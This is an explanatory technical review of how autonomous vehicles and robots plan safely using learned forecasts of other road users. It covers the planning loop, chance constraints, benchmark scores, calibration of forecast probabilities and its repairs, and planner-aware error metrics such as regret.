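# Safe planning with learned forecasts of other agents' behavior

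## How a planner uses a learned forecast of other agents

Self-driving cars, delivery robots and drones move among people and machines they do not control. To choose a safe path, they must estimate where everyone nearby will be over the next several seconds. In self-driving cars, that estimate now usually comes from a machine-learning model trained on recordings of real traffic. The *ego agent* is the car or robot whose planning is under discussion. Its *forecaster* is the learned model that predicts the future paths of other agents (pedestrians, cyclists, drivers, other robots), and its *planner* is the part that chooses its own next moves.

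*Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 works, separates reactive planners, which respond only to where obstacles are now, from active planners, which predict where obstacles will go. Reactive planners are fast. Active planners can avoid a danger before it arises, but they do worse in dense crowds, where prediction is hard. The simplest forecasts are not learned and just extend each agent's current velocity in a straight line. This method predicts that a pedestrian standing at a kerb will stay there forever, because their velocity is zero. A learned forecaster can also use the map, the traffic lights and how the pedestrian approached the kerb.

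### The planning loop

The ego agent's software repeats a short cycle. It uses cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with a laser) to list nearby objects with their positions, headings, speeds and sizes. The forecaster turns the last few seconds of this list into predictions, and the planner picks a path for the ego agent that extends several seconds ahead. The ego agent follows only the first fraction of a second of that path before the cycle restarts with new sensor data.

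*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the US robotaxi company Waymo, gives typical numbers. Its planner ran in simulation at ten cycles a second. Each cycle, the model generated 128 candidate paths for the car. The planner chose the path with the smallest average distance to the others, adjusted by a bonus for progress along the route, and executed the first 0.1 seconds of it.

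Replanning this often makes many forecast errors harmless, since the next cycle can correct them. How many depends on the brakes. Take a car that travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) toward a pedestrian who stands at the kerb 30 m ahead. The forecast gives a 90% chance that the pedestrian waits and a 10% chance that the pedestrian crosses in front of the car. With a deceleration of 5 m/s², the car needs v²/2a = 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. It will reach the pedestrian in 3 seconds, so the last point from which it can still stop in time lies 20 m ahead, 2 seconds away. (This ignores delays in sensing and braking.)

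The loop runs 20 times in those 2 seconds. If the pedestrian steps out during that time, a new forecast reflects it and the car stops. But if the pedestrian steps out when the car is 8 m away, the car hits them at √(10² − 2 × 5 × 8) ≈ 4.5 m/s even under full braking. The planner therefore has to decide before the 20 m point whether to pass at full speed, based only on the forecast.

### What a forecaster outputs

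The most common format is a short list of paths, each a series of future positions with a probability attached. Each path stands for a *mode*, one of several distinct futures such as "waits" or "crosses". Some forecasters also give the spread around each path, usually as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for each moment. A single Gaussian does badly when the future forks. As Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, point out, it tends to average the branches and put the car halfway between turning right and going straight. A mixture of Gaussians avoids this by giving every mode its own center and spread:

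$$p(y \mid s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{N}(y_t;\, \mu_t^k, \Sigma_t^k)$$

Here s is the observed scene, y_t the other agent's position at time step t, p_k the probability of mode k, and μ and Σ the center and spread of that mode at each step. Other forecasters predict the probability that each cell of a grid will be occupied, rather than where each agent will be. Grids represent odd shapes and unknown objects well, but they don't record which object is which.

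A planner in traffic also needs to know which futures go together. Many forecasters treat each agent separately, and separate forecasts can combine into scenes that make no sense, such as two drivers who both go first through the same narrow gap. Joint forecasters avoid this by sampling whole scenes. In the model of Baniodeh and colleagues, the output for eight agents is a sequence of small discrete movements, which the model generates much as a language model generates words:

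$$p(A_1, \dots, A_T \mid S) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \prod_{m=1}^{8} p(a_t^m \mid A_{<t}, S)$$

At each step, the model samples a movement for every agent, given the scene and everything that all eight agents did in earlier steps, so one agent's move can influence another's a step later. To get a compact forecast, the researchers sampled 64 sets of paths this way and clustered them into 12 representative paths per agent, with probabilities. *VL-DPO* (2026) describes a forecaster that also produces 12 paths each for the ego vehicle and its seven nearest neighbors.

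These models learn by imitation, through training that raises the probability they assign to what the recorded agents did. Baniodeh and colleagues used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, cut into 541 million examples in which the model sees 5 seconds of history and predicts the next 11. Public datasets are several hundred times smaller. Wang and colleagues list 574 hours for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and 763 for Argoverse 2, the two best-known benchmarks.

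Even with more hours of recordings, each recorded scene has only one outcome, as Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mode-as-Sequence*. A recording of a pedestrian at a kerb shows that the person waited or crossed, but not that they had a 10% chance of crossing, so the model has to infer that probability from similar-looking scenes. A common training method corrects only the predicted path closest to the real one. Zhou and colleagues explain that this often produces near-duplicate paths with confidence scores that are hard to tell apart.

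### Explicit and implicit forecasts in current systems

In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), forecasting and planning share one large model, whose final stage predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectories. The full model is too big to run in a vehicle, so engineers train smaller models to imitate it, and those drive the car. A separate onboard layer then verifies each proposed trajectory. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer checks for violations of physical limits and traffic laws and for the risk of a collision. Checking for collision risk requires some estimate of where others will be, so the layer probably reduces the system's dependence on forecasts but doesn't eliminate it.

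Other companies have gone further toward a single network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as builders of "end-to-end" systems, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. These systems may differ less from Waymo's than the marketing suggests. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, argues that Waymo also trains its network end to end and differs mainly in keeping separate modules inside it.

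For safety, engineers need to be able to read the forecast. They can compare an explicit forecast of 10% with what pedestrians later did. In a pure end-to-end network, any forecast is implicit in the internal activations, so they have to extract it first. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* using probes, which are simple linear classifiers. They trained the probes on a network's internal activations to predict which cell of an 8 × 8 grid around the car a nearby vehicle would occupy 1 to 4 seconds later.

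The networks held such information, and the same kind of probe found less of it in the raw input. But in near-collisions it often appeared too late to help, even in networks that drove well in closed-loop tests (where the ego agent carries out its plan and its actions affect what happens next). When the researchers replaced a wrong internal prediction with the right one, the plan they decoded from the network generally shifted toward a safer path. Some networks also drove worse after the researchers removed other vehicles from the scene, which should have made driving easier. These were research models in a simulator, and commercial networks may behave differently. Still, the effect of replacing predictions is good evidence that a planner with no visible forecast can depend on an internal one.

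### Three ways to plan with a forecast

The simplest planner treats the most likely path as certain. In the running example, the most likely mode is "waits", so the car holds 10 m/s. This method needs little computation and gives smooth driving. However, the car would drive the same way whether the chance of crossing was 0.1% or 49%.

A more careful planner puts a limit on the probability of collision. Among all paths x that the car could follow, it looks for the one with the lowest cost J (travel time, discomfort and so on) that satisfies a *chance constraint*:

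$$\min_x J(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\left(\min_{t} \lVert x_t - Y_t \rVert < r\right) \le \delta$$

Y_t is the other agent's uncertain position at time t, r is the distance at which the two would touch, and δ is the risk that the designers accept. With a handful of modes, the left side is a weighted sum: the probability of each mode times the probability of a collision if that mode comes true. Suppose that holding 10 m/s is harmless if the pedestrian waits and always ends in a collision if the pedestrian crosses. The risk is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 10%. With δ at 1% the planner must reject that path and slow down. (An acceptable δ for a real car would be far smaller, but 1% keeps the arithmetic simple.)

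With joint samples, the planner can estimate the risk as the share of sampled futures in which the paths collide. Estimating a small risk takes many samples. If none of 64 independent samples contains a collision, the probability the forecaster assigns to a collision could still be as high as about 4.6%, at 95% confidence.

Designers have varied the constraint in several ways. Shen and colleagues describe a planner that tolerates more risk in the distant part of the path, where forecasts are vague and there will be time to replan. Another planner replaces the probability of a collision with conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over the worst few percent of outcomes, so that the constraint accounts for how severe a collision would be as well as how likely it is.

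The third approach is to draw a *prediction region*, a set of positions meant to contain the other agent's true path with a stated probability, and to keep the ego agent out of all of it. If the region R_t satisfies

$$P(Y_t \in R_t \text{ for all } t) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

and the ego agent always stays at least r away from R_t, then a collision can happen only when the true path leaves the region, which has a probability of at most α. The planner no longer has to weigh one mode against another. One popular way to size such regions, conformal prediction, uses the forecaster's errors on data held back from training.

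The choice of α can change the car's behavior abruptly. A region with 90% coverage can end at the kerb, because "waits" alone accounts for 90%, so the car drives on. At 95%, the region has to extend into the road, and the car must be ready to stop. Shen and colleagues note that risk-aware planners can become overly conservative when uncertainty is high, and in a crowd the regions may cover every way forward, so that the robot stands still.

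### How researchers score forecasts

Researchers usually compare forecasters in *open-loop tests*, which use recorded data, so the other agents cannot respond to the ego agent. Most standard scores measure the distance in meters between the predicted and true paths.

| Score | Definition | Depends on the stated probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Average displacement error (ADE) | Mean distance between predicted and true position over all time steps | No |
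| Final displacement error (FDE) | The same distance at the last time step only | No |
| minADE, minFDE | ADE or FDE of whichever of the K predicted paths came closest | No |
| Miss rate | Share of agents for which none of the K paths came close enough (within 2 m at the end point, in one common version) | No |
| Mean average precision (mAP) | How well high-confidence paths match the truth across all confidence thresholds, averaged over types of movement such as left turns | Only on their order |

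Suppose the pedestrian does cross, starting at once and walking at 1.4 m/s. Over the 3 seconds before the car arrives, the path "waits" has an ADE of about 2 m and an FDE of 4.2 m. A forecast that lists both "waits" and "crosses" has a minADE near zero, because minADE counts only the more accurate path. Its score would be the same if it had given the crossing a probability of 0.1% instead of 10%. Best-of-K scores measure whether the forecast included a path close to the true one, but a chance constraint also depends on the probability assigned to that path.

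mAP comes closer, since it ranks the paths by confidence. In the standard version, only the most confident match for each agent counts as correct, and any further match counts as an error. Yet if a forecaster halved all its confidence scores, the order would stay the same and so would the mAP. Zhou and colleagues, whose forecaster won Waymo's 2025 interaction prediction challenge, do not require the scores to sum to 1, on the ground that their ranking is enough for planning. That holds for a planner that follows the likeliest path. A planner with a chance constraint would take the halved scores at face value and accept twice the risk it was set to allow.

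Some scores use the probabilities directly. Brier-minFDE, for example, adds (1 − p)² to the minFDE, where p is the probability of the closest path. In the crossing case, this adds 0.81 if the forecast probability was 10% and about 1.00 if it was 0.1%. A hundredfold difference in forecast probability therefore changes the score by the same amount as 19 cm of endpoint error.

Researchers disagree about whether better forecasting scores mean better driving. Wang and colleagues warn that progress in forecasting alone does not necessarily improve the whole system, partly because benchmarks assume flawless perception and leave out the planner. Baniodeh and colleagues found that as they trained larger models with more computing power, open-loop errors and the number of failed closed-loop scenarios both fell. However, they compared models of a single design, while the studies that found no such link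 compared different designs. They also counted driving much faster or slower than the human had as a failure, so their result does not measure collision risk.

### The four assumptions behind a safety claim

A planner that enforces the chance constraint with δ at 1% limits the collision probability it computes from the forecast to 1%. We need four assumptions to conclude from this that the car will actually collide in at most 1% of encounters like the one at the kerb.

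1. The probabilities are right. Of all the pedestrians to whom the forecaster gives a 10% chance of crossing, 10% do cross. This property is called calibration. If 30% of them cross, the true risk of holding speed is three times the computed one.

2. Deployment resembles the data. Even a forecaster that is right about its recordings may be wrong elsewhere. One in ten may be the correct figure for the streets where the company collected its data and far too low outside a school at the end of the day.

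3. Others do not react to the plan. The 10% describes pedestrians who faced a car driven the way the recorded cars were driven. If the planner slows down, the pedestrian may read this as an invitation and go. Recordings cannot show this, because they contain only the reaction to what the recorded car did. Waymo raises the same problem about testing on replayed traffic, which it calls "completely indifferent to your actions".

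4. Bounds on forecast error carry over to collisions. A typical bound says that at any given moment the pedestrian is within, say, 1 m of the predicted position in 99% of cases. A collision can happen at any moment of the encounter. Over the 30 time steps before the car arrives, the 1% failures could add up to as much as 30%. The planner's own search can make matters worse: it looks for the fastest path that the forecast permits, and some of those paths look safe only because the forecast is wrong there.

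## Calibration: whether forecast probabilities match what happens

Recordings are enough to test calibration. An engineer groups past forecasts by their stated probability (near 10%, near 20% and so on) and counts how often the forecast event happened in each group. A *reliability diagram* plots this observed frequency against the forecast probability, and a calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal.

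*Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It sorts N forecasts into bins by their probability and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\, \lvert f_b - \bar{p}_b \rvert$$

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b, f_b is the share of them that came true, and p̄_b is their average forecast probability. A perfect score is zero.

A low ECE can hide large relative errors in small probabilities, which matter most for safety. Suppose a forecaster gives every pedestrian a 0.1% chance of crossing, and 1% of them cross. The ECE is only 0.009, but the risk is ten times what the planner computed. Small probabilities also take a lot of data to check. Out of 10,000 pedestrians with a 0.1% forecast, about 10 should cross, but the number will often be as low as 7 or as high as 13 by chance.

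For continuous positions, the test counts how often the true position falls inside a region. Take a two-dimensional Gaussian forecast with center μ and covariance Σ. The Mahalanobis distance d measures how far the true position y lies from the center, in units of the forecast's own spread:

$$d^2 = (y-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (y-\mu), \qquad P(d^2 \le c) = 1 - e^{-c/2}$$

The second formula is the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, which d² follows if the forecast is correct. Setting c to 1, 4 and 9 shows that 39%, 86% and 99% of outcomes should fall inside the ellipses at one, two and three standard deviations (sigma). The more familiar 68%, 95% and 99.7% apply to one dimension. A forecaster is overconfident if only 60% of pedestrians end up inside the 3-sigma ellipse, but underconfident at the 1-sigma level if 60% end up inside that ellipse.

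### Calibrated forecasts can still be poor

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pedestrians cross. Forecaster A gives every pedestrian a 10% chance of crossing, which is the base rate. Forecaster B gives 46% to 200 pedestrians, of whom 92 cross, and 1% to the other 800, of whom 8 cross. Both have an ECE of zero, but a planner that accepts a 1% risk has to slow down for all 1,000 pedestrians if it uses A and for only 200 if it uses B.

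B's forecasts are *sharper*, meaning their probabilities are closer to 0 or 1. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), rewards sharpness as well as calibration. It is 0.090 for A and 0.058 for B, and lower is better.

Calibration is also separate from accuracy, meaning how close a forecast is to the true path. Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, compared three forecasters on drone recordings of German highways. The one with the lowest calibration error (0.10, against 0.12 and 0.17) was the least accurate. Its predicted final position was more than 2 m off in 31% of cases, against 1% and 2% for the others.

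A forecaster can be calibrated on average but not in each kind of situation, which can be dangerous when the base rate is low. Suppose 50 of 10,000 pedestrians cross the road, and 40 of those 50 are among the 500 pedestrians standing at a school gate. A forecaster that gives every pedestrian a 0.5% chance of crossing is calibrated overall. But a planner that slows down only when the forecast exceeds 1% will drive past the school at full speed, even though the true chance that a pedestrian there crosses is 8%.

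Real forecasts show similar differences between groups. In *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), forecast errors on several driving datasets fell into a low-error and a high-error cluster, and a scene could move between them as it unfolded. A single spread fitted to both clusters would be too wide in easy moments and too narrow in hard ones. Calibration can also depend on the time horizon. For one pedestrian forecaster in *Pose and Semantic Map Based Probabilistic Forecast of Vulnerable Road Users' Trajectories* (2021), the reliability curve was closer to the diagonal at 2.5 seconds than at 0.4 seconds. Engineers can run the test separately for each time horizon, type of road user or type of place, but every split leaves fewer cases per group.

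### Why forecasters come out miscalibrated

Best-of-K scores such as minADE ignore probabilities, so a team that uses them to select models has no reason to get the probabilities right. Training a model only on the closest of N sampled paths also distorts its probabilities. Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, proved that for large N the density that minimizes this loss is roughly the square root of the true probability density. This is because adding a sample where there are already many barely reduces the loss, while adding one in an empty area reduces it a lot on the rare occasions when someone goes there.

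If the true density is nine times as high in one area as in another of the same size, the learned density is only three times as high, so probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. Thiede and Brahma confirmed the result numerically by drawing 50,000 points from a bell curve and trying different powers of the true density as the forecast, with 256 samples each. The power 0.5 gave the lowest loss.

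Most forecasters that output a Gaussian learn by maximizing likelihood instead. For one position, the loss is, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{2}d^2$$

In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) attribute much of the miscalibration to this loss. Minimizing the first term reduces the spread, while minimizing the second increases it, and they argue that training may fail to balance the two. They add that the loss tends to push d² toward zero, although correct forecasts should produce a wide range of values.

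Hetzel, Turacan and colleagues (2026), in *DD-MDN*, take the opposite view. They point out that likelihood is a strictly proper scoring rule, so only the true distribution achieves the best expected score. A short calculation supports them. Suppose the errors around the center have standard deviation τ in each direction, and the model gives every forecast the spread s. The average loss is then log s² + τ²/s², which is smallest at s = τ. Increasing s above τ still reduces d², but the log term rises faster than the τ²/s² term falls.

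The guarantee holds for a model that can represent the true distribution and has unlimited data. Real models can lack both. If a network fits its training paths to within 0.5 m, training by likelihood gives it a predicted spread of 0.5 m. If its errors on new paths are 1 m, the 3-sigma ellipse contains 68% of outcomes instead of 99%. Something like this probably happened on ETH, the smallest dataset Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues used, where they report overfitting. The 3-sigma ellipses of one likelihood-trained network there contained only about 62% of the true positions.

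A forecast distribution with the wrong shape causes a different error. On another dataset, ZARA, a likelihood-trained network had 67% of outcomes inside its 1-sigma ellipse (39% would be right) but only 95% inside its 3-sigma ellipse (99% would be right). It was underconfident near the center and overconfident in the tails, which are the part that matters for collisions. One would expect this if most pedestrians walk steadily, a few turn sharply, and the model cannot tell which ones will turn.

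Hetzel and colleagues' results suggest that training on likelihood can work well when the forecast is more flexible. Their model outputs a mixture of Gaussians. They measured reliability as the agreement between stated confidence levels and observed frequencies, with 100% as perfect. On three pedestrian benchmarks their model averaged 91.8%, 94.3% and 98.3%, while the best competitors, which aimed at best-of-K accuracy, reached 85.9%, 87.6% and 89.2%. The same likelihood loss still gave 92% to 98% on larger datasets when they used plain network layers instead of their diffusion-based design. The comparison with competitors is rougher because some of them output only samples, so the researchers had to estimate a density from those samples. Those competitors also came out overconfident, the opposite of what the square-root theorem predicts, so the theorem may not describe how such models behave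 in practice.

Overall, limited data and the single Gaussian seem more to blame than the loss itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likewise says that a proper training objective does not guarantee a calibrated deep network. A better likelihood does not always bring better calibration either. In *AeroCast*, Ullah and Baca (2026) trained five forecasters of drone flight, and the one with by far the best likelihood had a calibration error of 0.647, while the rest ranged from 0.64 to 0.68. By their formula, only severe overconfidence can produce calibration errors that high. This is hard to reconcile with their minimum spread of 5 cm and average position error of 5.5 cm, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

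### Calibration on driving data

Few calibration measurements on large driving datasets have been published, and their results differ. In *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), the predicted mode probabilities were close to the observed frequencies. However, a mode counted as correct if it was closer to the true path than the other listed modes. One mode always is, even when all of them are wrong, so this result is weaker than showing that pedestrians given a 10% chance of crossing do cross 10% of the time. *LaserFlow* (2020) tested positions directly on the ATG4D driving dataset, and the predicted spread matched the observed spread both along and across the direction of travel.

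*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) tested two learned forecasters on two driving datasets. Both gave the true paths much higher likelihood than a constant-velocity forecast with a fixed spread did. The paper calls the constant-velocity forecast's uncertainty estimates "catastrophically miscalibrated". But the learned forecasters' likelihoods fell markedly as the forecasts extended from 3 to 8 seconds ahead. Some of that decline is unavoidable, since even a perfect forecast becomes vaguer with time. On Chugh and Dorn's highway data, both of their forecasters erred toward caution, because their predicted regions contained more outcomes than intended at most confidence levels.

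The best-known benchmark, the Waymo challenge, is of little help in assessing calibration. Zhou and colleagues use its official ranking score, mAP, to judge confidence calibration, but mAP depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Miscalibration has also occurred on public roads. The robotaxi company Zoox recalled its software over an "inaccurately confident prediction".

### Does better calibration make plans safer?

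Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues tested this with four existing pedestrian forecasters: a plain recurrent network (VLSTM), a recurrent network that takes neighbors into account (SLSTM) and two graph networks (Social-STGCNN and DSTIGCN). They trained each one with the likelihood loss and again with a new loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lvert \hat{F}(c_j) - F(c_j) \rvert + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lvert \mu_i - X_i \rvert$$

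F is the chi-squared curve, and F̂ is a smoothed estimate of how d² is distributed across the N pedestrians at a given moment. The first part compares the two curves at k points, and the second keeps the predicted centers μ near the true positions X. The weight β balances the two parts.

The data came from four recorded scenes. The forecasters took 3.2 seconds of movement as input and predicted the next 4.8. For the planning trials, the researchers placed a simulated robot in held-out recordings and gave it a start and a goal. They ran 44 trials in ETH, 64 in HOTEL, 108 in ZARA and 52 in UNIV. The planner used a chance constraint that allowed a 20% probability of collision. Each table entry gives the result with the likelihood loss first, then with the new loss. Calibration error is the average gap between actual and ideal coverage over 100 confidence levels.

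| Scene | Forecaster | Calibration error | Success rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | VLSTM | 0.119 → 0.049 | 77% → 91% | 16% → 9% |
| ETH | SLSTM | 0.091 → 0.088 | 86% → 82% | 9% → 16% |
| ETH | Social-STGCNN | 0.107 → 0.162 | 95% → 93% | 5% → 7% |
| ETH | DSTIGCN | 0.157 → 0.060 | 80% → 91% | 20% → 9% |
| HOTEL | VLSTM | 0.106 → 0.072 | 91% → 89% | 9% → 11% |
| HOTEL | SLSTM | 0.113 → 0.102 | 95% → 91% | 5% → 9% |
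| HOTEL | Social-STGCNN | 0.228 → 0.122 | 80% → 86% | 20% → 14% |
| HOTEL | DSTIGCN | 0.073 → 0.067 | 94% → 91% | 6% → 9% |
| ZARA | VLSTM | 0.185 → 0.047 | 80% → 85% | 18% → 11% |
| ZARA | SLSTM | 0.177 → 0.046 | 82% → 84% | 16% → 12% |
| ZARA | Social-STGCNN | 0.084 → 0.046 | 75% → 77% | 22% → 20% |
| ZARA | DSTIGCN | 0.089 → 0.071 | 81% → 84% | 15% → 15% |
| UNIV | VLSTM | 0.081 → 0.035 | 83% → 90% | 17% → 10% |
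| UNIV | SLSTM | 0.098 → 0.042 | 85% → 85% | 15% → 13% |
| UNIV | Social-STGCNN | 0.132 → 0.056 | 71% → 85% | 29% → 15% |
| UNIV | DSTIGCN | 0.111 → 0.026 | 75% → 77% | 23% → 21% |

Calibration improved in 15 of the 16 pairs. Success and collision rates each improved in 10 pairs, worsened in 5 and stayed the same in 1. The average collision rate fell from 15.3% to 12.6%. A 10-to-5 split is weak evidence on its own, since a fair coin gives at least 10 heads in 15 tosses about 15% of the time. Many differences are also tiny. In ETH, a single trial accounts for two percentage points.

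In the ten pairs where calibration error fell by more than 0.035, success rose nine times and stayed level once. In the other six, success fell five times and rose once. The cutoff was chosen after seeing the results, so it makes the pattern look cleaner than it is, but the researchers also note that small gains in calibration brought no clear benefit. In the most striking case, DSTIGCN in ETH, the new loss almost tripled average position error, from 1.14 m to 3.25 m, yet collisions fell from 20% to 9%.

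Some of the benefit may come from wider ellipses and more caution rather than from correct probabilities. The robot took longer to reach its goal in 13 of the 16 pairs, and about twice as long in that DSTIGCN case. The researchers could have separated these effects by also running the old forecasts with every ellipse enlarged by a fixed factor, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. They also retuned the training settings for the new loss but kept the published settings for the old one, which favors the new loss.

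The paper describes no model of how pedestrians respond to the robot, so they apparently kept to their recorded tracks even when it was in the way. Real people would step aside to avoid some of these collisions and perhaps walk into new ones.

The researchers also trained DSTIGCN on three scenes and tested its forecasts on the fourth. These tests did not include planning trials.

| Scene | Calibration error, familiar scene | Calibration error, unfamiliar scene |
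|---|---|---|
| ETH | 0.157 → 0.060 | 0.274 → 0.183 |
| HOTEL | 0.073 → 0.067 | 0.150 → 0.088 |
| ZARA | 0.089 → 0.071 | 0.103 → 0.144 |
| UNIV | 0.111 → 0.026 | 0.255 → 0.191 |
| Average | 0.109 → 0.056 | 0.196 → 0.152 |

The new loss still improved calibration on average, though it made calibration worse on ZARA. But the forecaster with the new loss was less well calibrated in unfamiliar scenes (0.152) than the one with the old loss was in familiar scenes (0.109).

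### Repairs and their limits

The cheapest repair is *temperature scaling*, which adjusts a finished forecaster with one number T. For a yes-or-no event, it divides the log-odds by T:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Engineers choose the T that gives held-out data the highest likelihood. With T = 2, a forecast of 10% becomes 25%, because odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3. Values of T below 1 make forecasts more extreme. For best-of-N training, Thiede and Brahma propose much the same correction, which raises the learned density to a power and rescales it.

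Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single parameter, reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from about 0.40 to 0.071 with no change in accuracy in *When to Act* (2026), a study of forecasting people's actions for assistive robots. For the pedestrian forecaster in *Pose and Semantic Map Based Probabilistic Forecast of Vulnerable Road Users' Trajectories*, using a separate temperature for each time horizon brought the ECE to 6.4%, but training with slightly blurred target positions worked better.

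Temperature scaling never changes the order of the forecasts, so it cannot improve a decision that depends only on which cases rank as most uncertain, according to *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a study of image labeling. It can help with a chance constraint, which depends on the forecast probability itself. But if a forecaster gives 0.5% both to the pedestrians at the school gate and to everyone else, the two forecasts will stay equal at any temperature. The right temperature also varies between tasks. In *BALAR* (2026), which concerns question-asking AI agents, every fitted temperature was above 1 on one task and below 1 on another.

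*Ensembles* train several networks from different starting points and treat their disagreement as extra uncertainty. The total covariance is the average spread that the networks predict plus the spread between their predictions. Chugh and Dorn found an ECE of 0.12 for an ensemble and 0.17 for a substitute that needs less computing and randomly switches off parts of one network. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) argues that ensembles multiply the computing power and memory needed, which are limited in a vehicle. Networks trained on the same recordings can also make the same mistake, which the spread between their predictions doesn't reveal.

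Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, avoid the extra computation by using one network that outputs a distribution over the mode probabilities. The network can distinguish a 10% probability based on a lot of evidence from one that is little more than a guess. However, recordings contain no true value for the amount of evidence, so the network's estimate of it is harder to check than the probability.

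Calibration losses, such as the one from Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues, are used during training. Their loss pools all the pedestrians at a given moment, so forecast ellipses that are too wide for some can offset ellipses that are too narrow for others. It improves average calibration but does not ensure good calibration in each kind of situation.

Some of this work uses "calibrated" in a different sense, to mean that uncertainty is higher where errors are larger. *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization* (Kose, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) added a loss that rewards high uncertainty where errors are large. On a dataset of 600,000 driving scenes, the loss raised the correlation between uncertainty and error by 17% and 19% for two forecasters. A planner can use such uncertainty estimates to identify doubtful forecasts. But doubling every estimate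 would leave the correlation unchanged, so the correlation does not show whether events forecast at 10% happen 10% of the time.

All of these repairs are fitted to past data, and Kose and colleagues cite earlier evidence that corrections made after training fail when conditions change. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tries to address this with a temperature that depends on how unusual the input appears. In familiar conditions, the method reduces to ordinary temperature scaling. Its weakness is that it also applies this ordinary correction to unfamiliar scenes that the anomaly detector misses.

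## How forecast errors become unsafe plans

Suppose the car will pass 0.8 m from the spot where the forecast puts the pedestrian. If the pedestrian is actually 1 m closer to the car's path, the car hits them, but if they are 1 m farther from it, the car misses them. The displacement error is 1 m in both cases, and neither error would have caused a collision if the planner had left 3 m of space. Standard benchmark scores don't depend on the plan, so they don't distinguish these cases.

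### Scores that take the plan into account

In 2020 Philion, Kar and Fidler introduced an early planner-aware score, the planning KL-divergence, for systems that detect objects. It runs a neural planner once on the detected objects and once on the true ones, and measures how much the two plans differ. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, object that a bad score may then be the planner's fault. Their alternative, which first appeared in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021), replaces the planner with a cost function c. This adds up terms such as steering effort, distance from the lane center and closeness to others, with weights fitted to human driving. The score multiplies each agent's ordinary error by a factor f:

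$$\text{PI-ADE} = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} f\big(a, \lvert \nabla_{\hat{s}}\, c \rvert\big) \cdot \text{ADE}_a$$

Ivanovic and Pavone weight forecast errors by the sensitivity of the planner's cost, meaning how much the cost changes when another agent's predicted position shifts slightly. In a simulated head-on encounter, they compared two forecasts with the same average displacement error. The sensitivity was 0.90 for the forecast that veered into the ego agent's path and 0.21 for the one that steered away. The weight is 1 plus any excess over the sensitivity of the true path, which was 0.57. The first forecast's error therefore counts a third more than the second's, with a weight of 1.33 compared with 1.

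A drawback of this factor for safety is that it rises only when the forecast looks more threatening than the truth, as in a false alarm. It stays at its minimum of 1 for the potentially fatal error of predicting that a pedestrian will stay on the kerb when they cross.

*Regret* avoids this problem because it starts from what the others really did. It measures how much worse the chosen plan was than the best plan in hindsight. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, proposed it as a way to find harmful forecast errors:

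$$\text{Regret} = \max_{a} R(a, h) - R(\hat{a}, h)$$

Here h is the observed behavior of the others, â is the plan the ego agent carried out, and R is the planner's own reward for progress, comfort and avoiding collisions. If a forecaster wrongly predicts that parked cars will pull out, but the car drives on anyway and that was the best plan, regret is zero. If it predicts that a stopped truck will move off and the car hits another vehicle while changing lanes behind the truck, regret is high.

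Rewards are hard to compare between scenes. In one simulation the truck collision had a regret of 11.4, while a needlessly sharp swerve at an intersection had 11.7. Nakamura and colleagues therefore replaced the reward of each plan with a probability proportional to exp(R), which puts every scene on a scale from 0 to 1. The collision then scored 0.56 and the swerve 0.34.

One test compared displacement error and regret on 96 simulated driving scenes, each 20 seconds long. The 20 scenes with the largest displacement errors overlapped by only 35% with the scenes selected by regret. In one scene with high displacement error that was not selected by regret, the forecaster kept predicting that a distant vehicle would change lanes.

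The researchers then trained the forecaster further on 20 of the scenes and let the car drive again. In held-out high-regret scenes, the total collision cost fell from 10.8 to 3.8 when those 20 were the scenes with the highest regret, but only to 7.2 when they were chosen at random. Training on all 76 available scenes lowered it most, to 1.2. These figures are all rough because there were only three held-out high-regret scenes.

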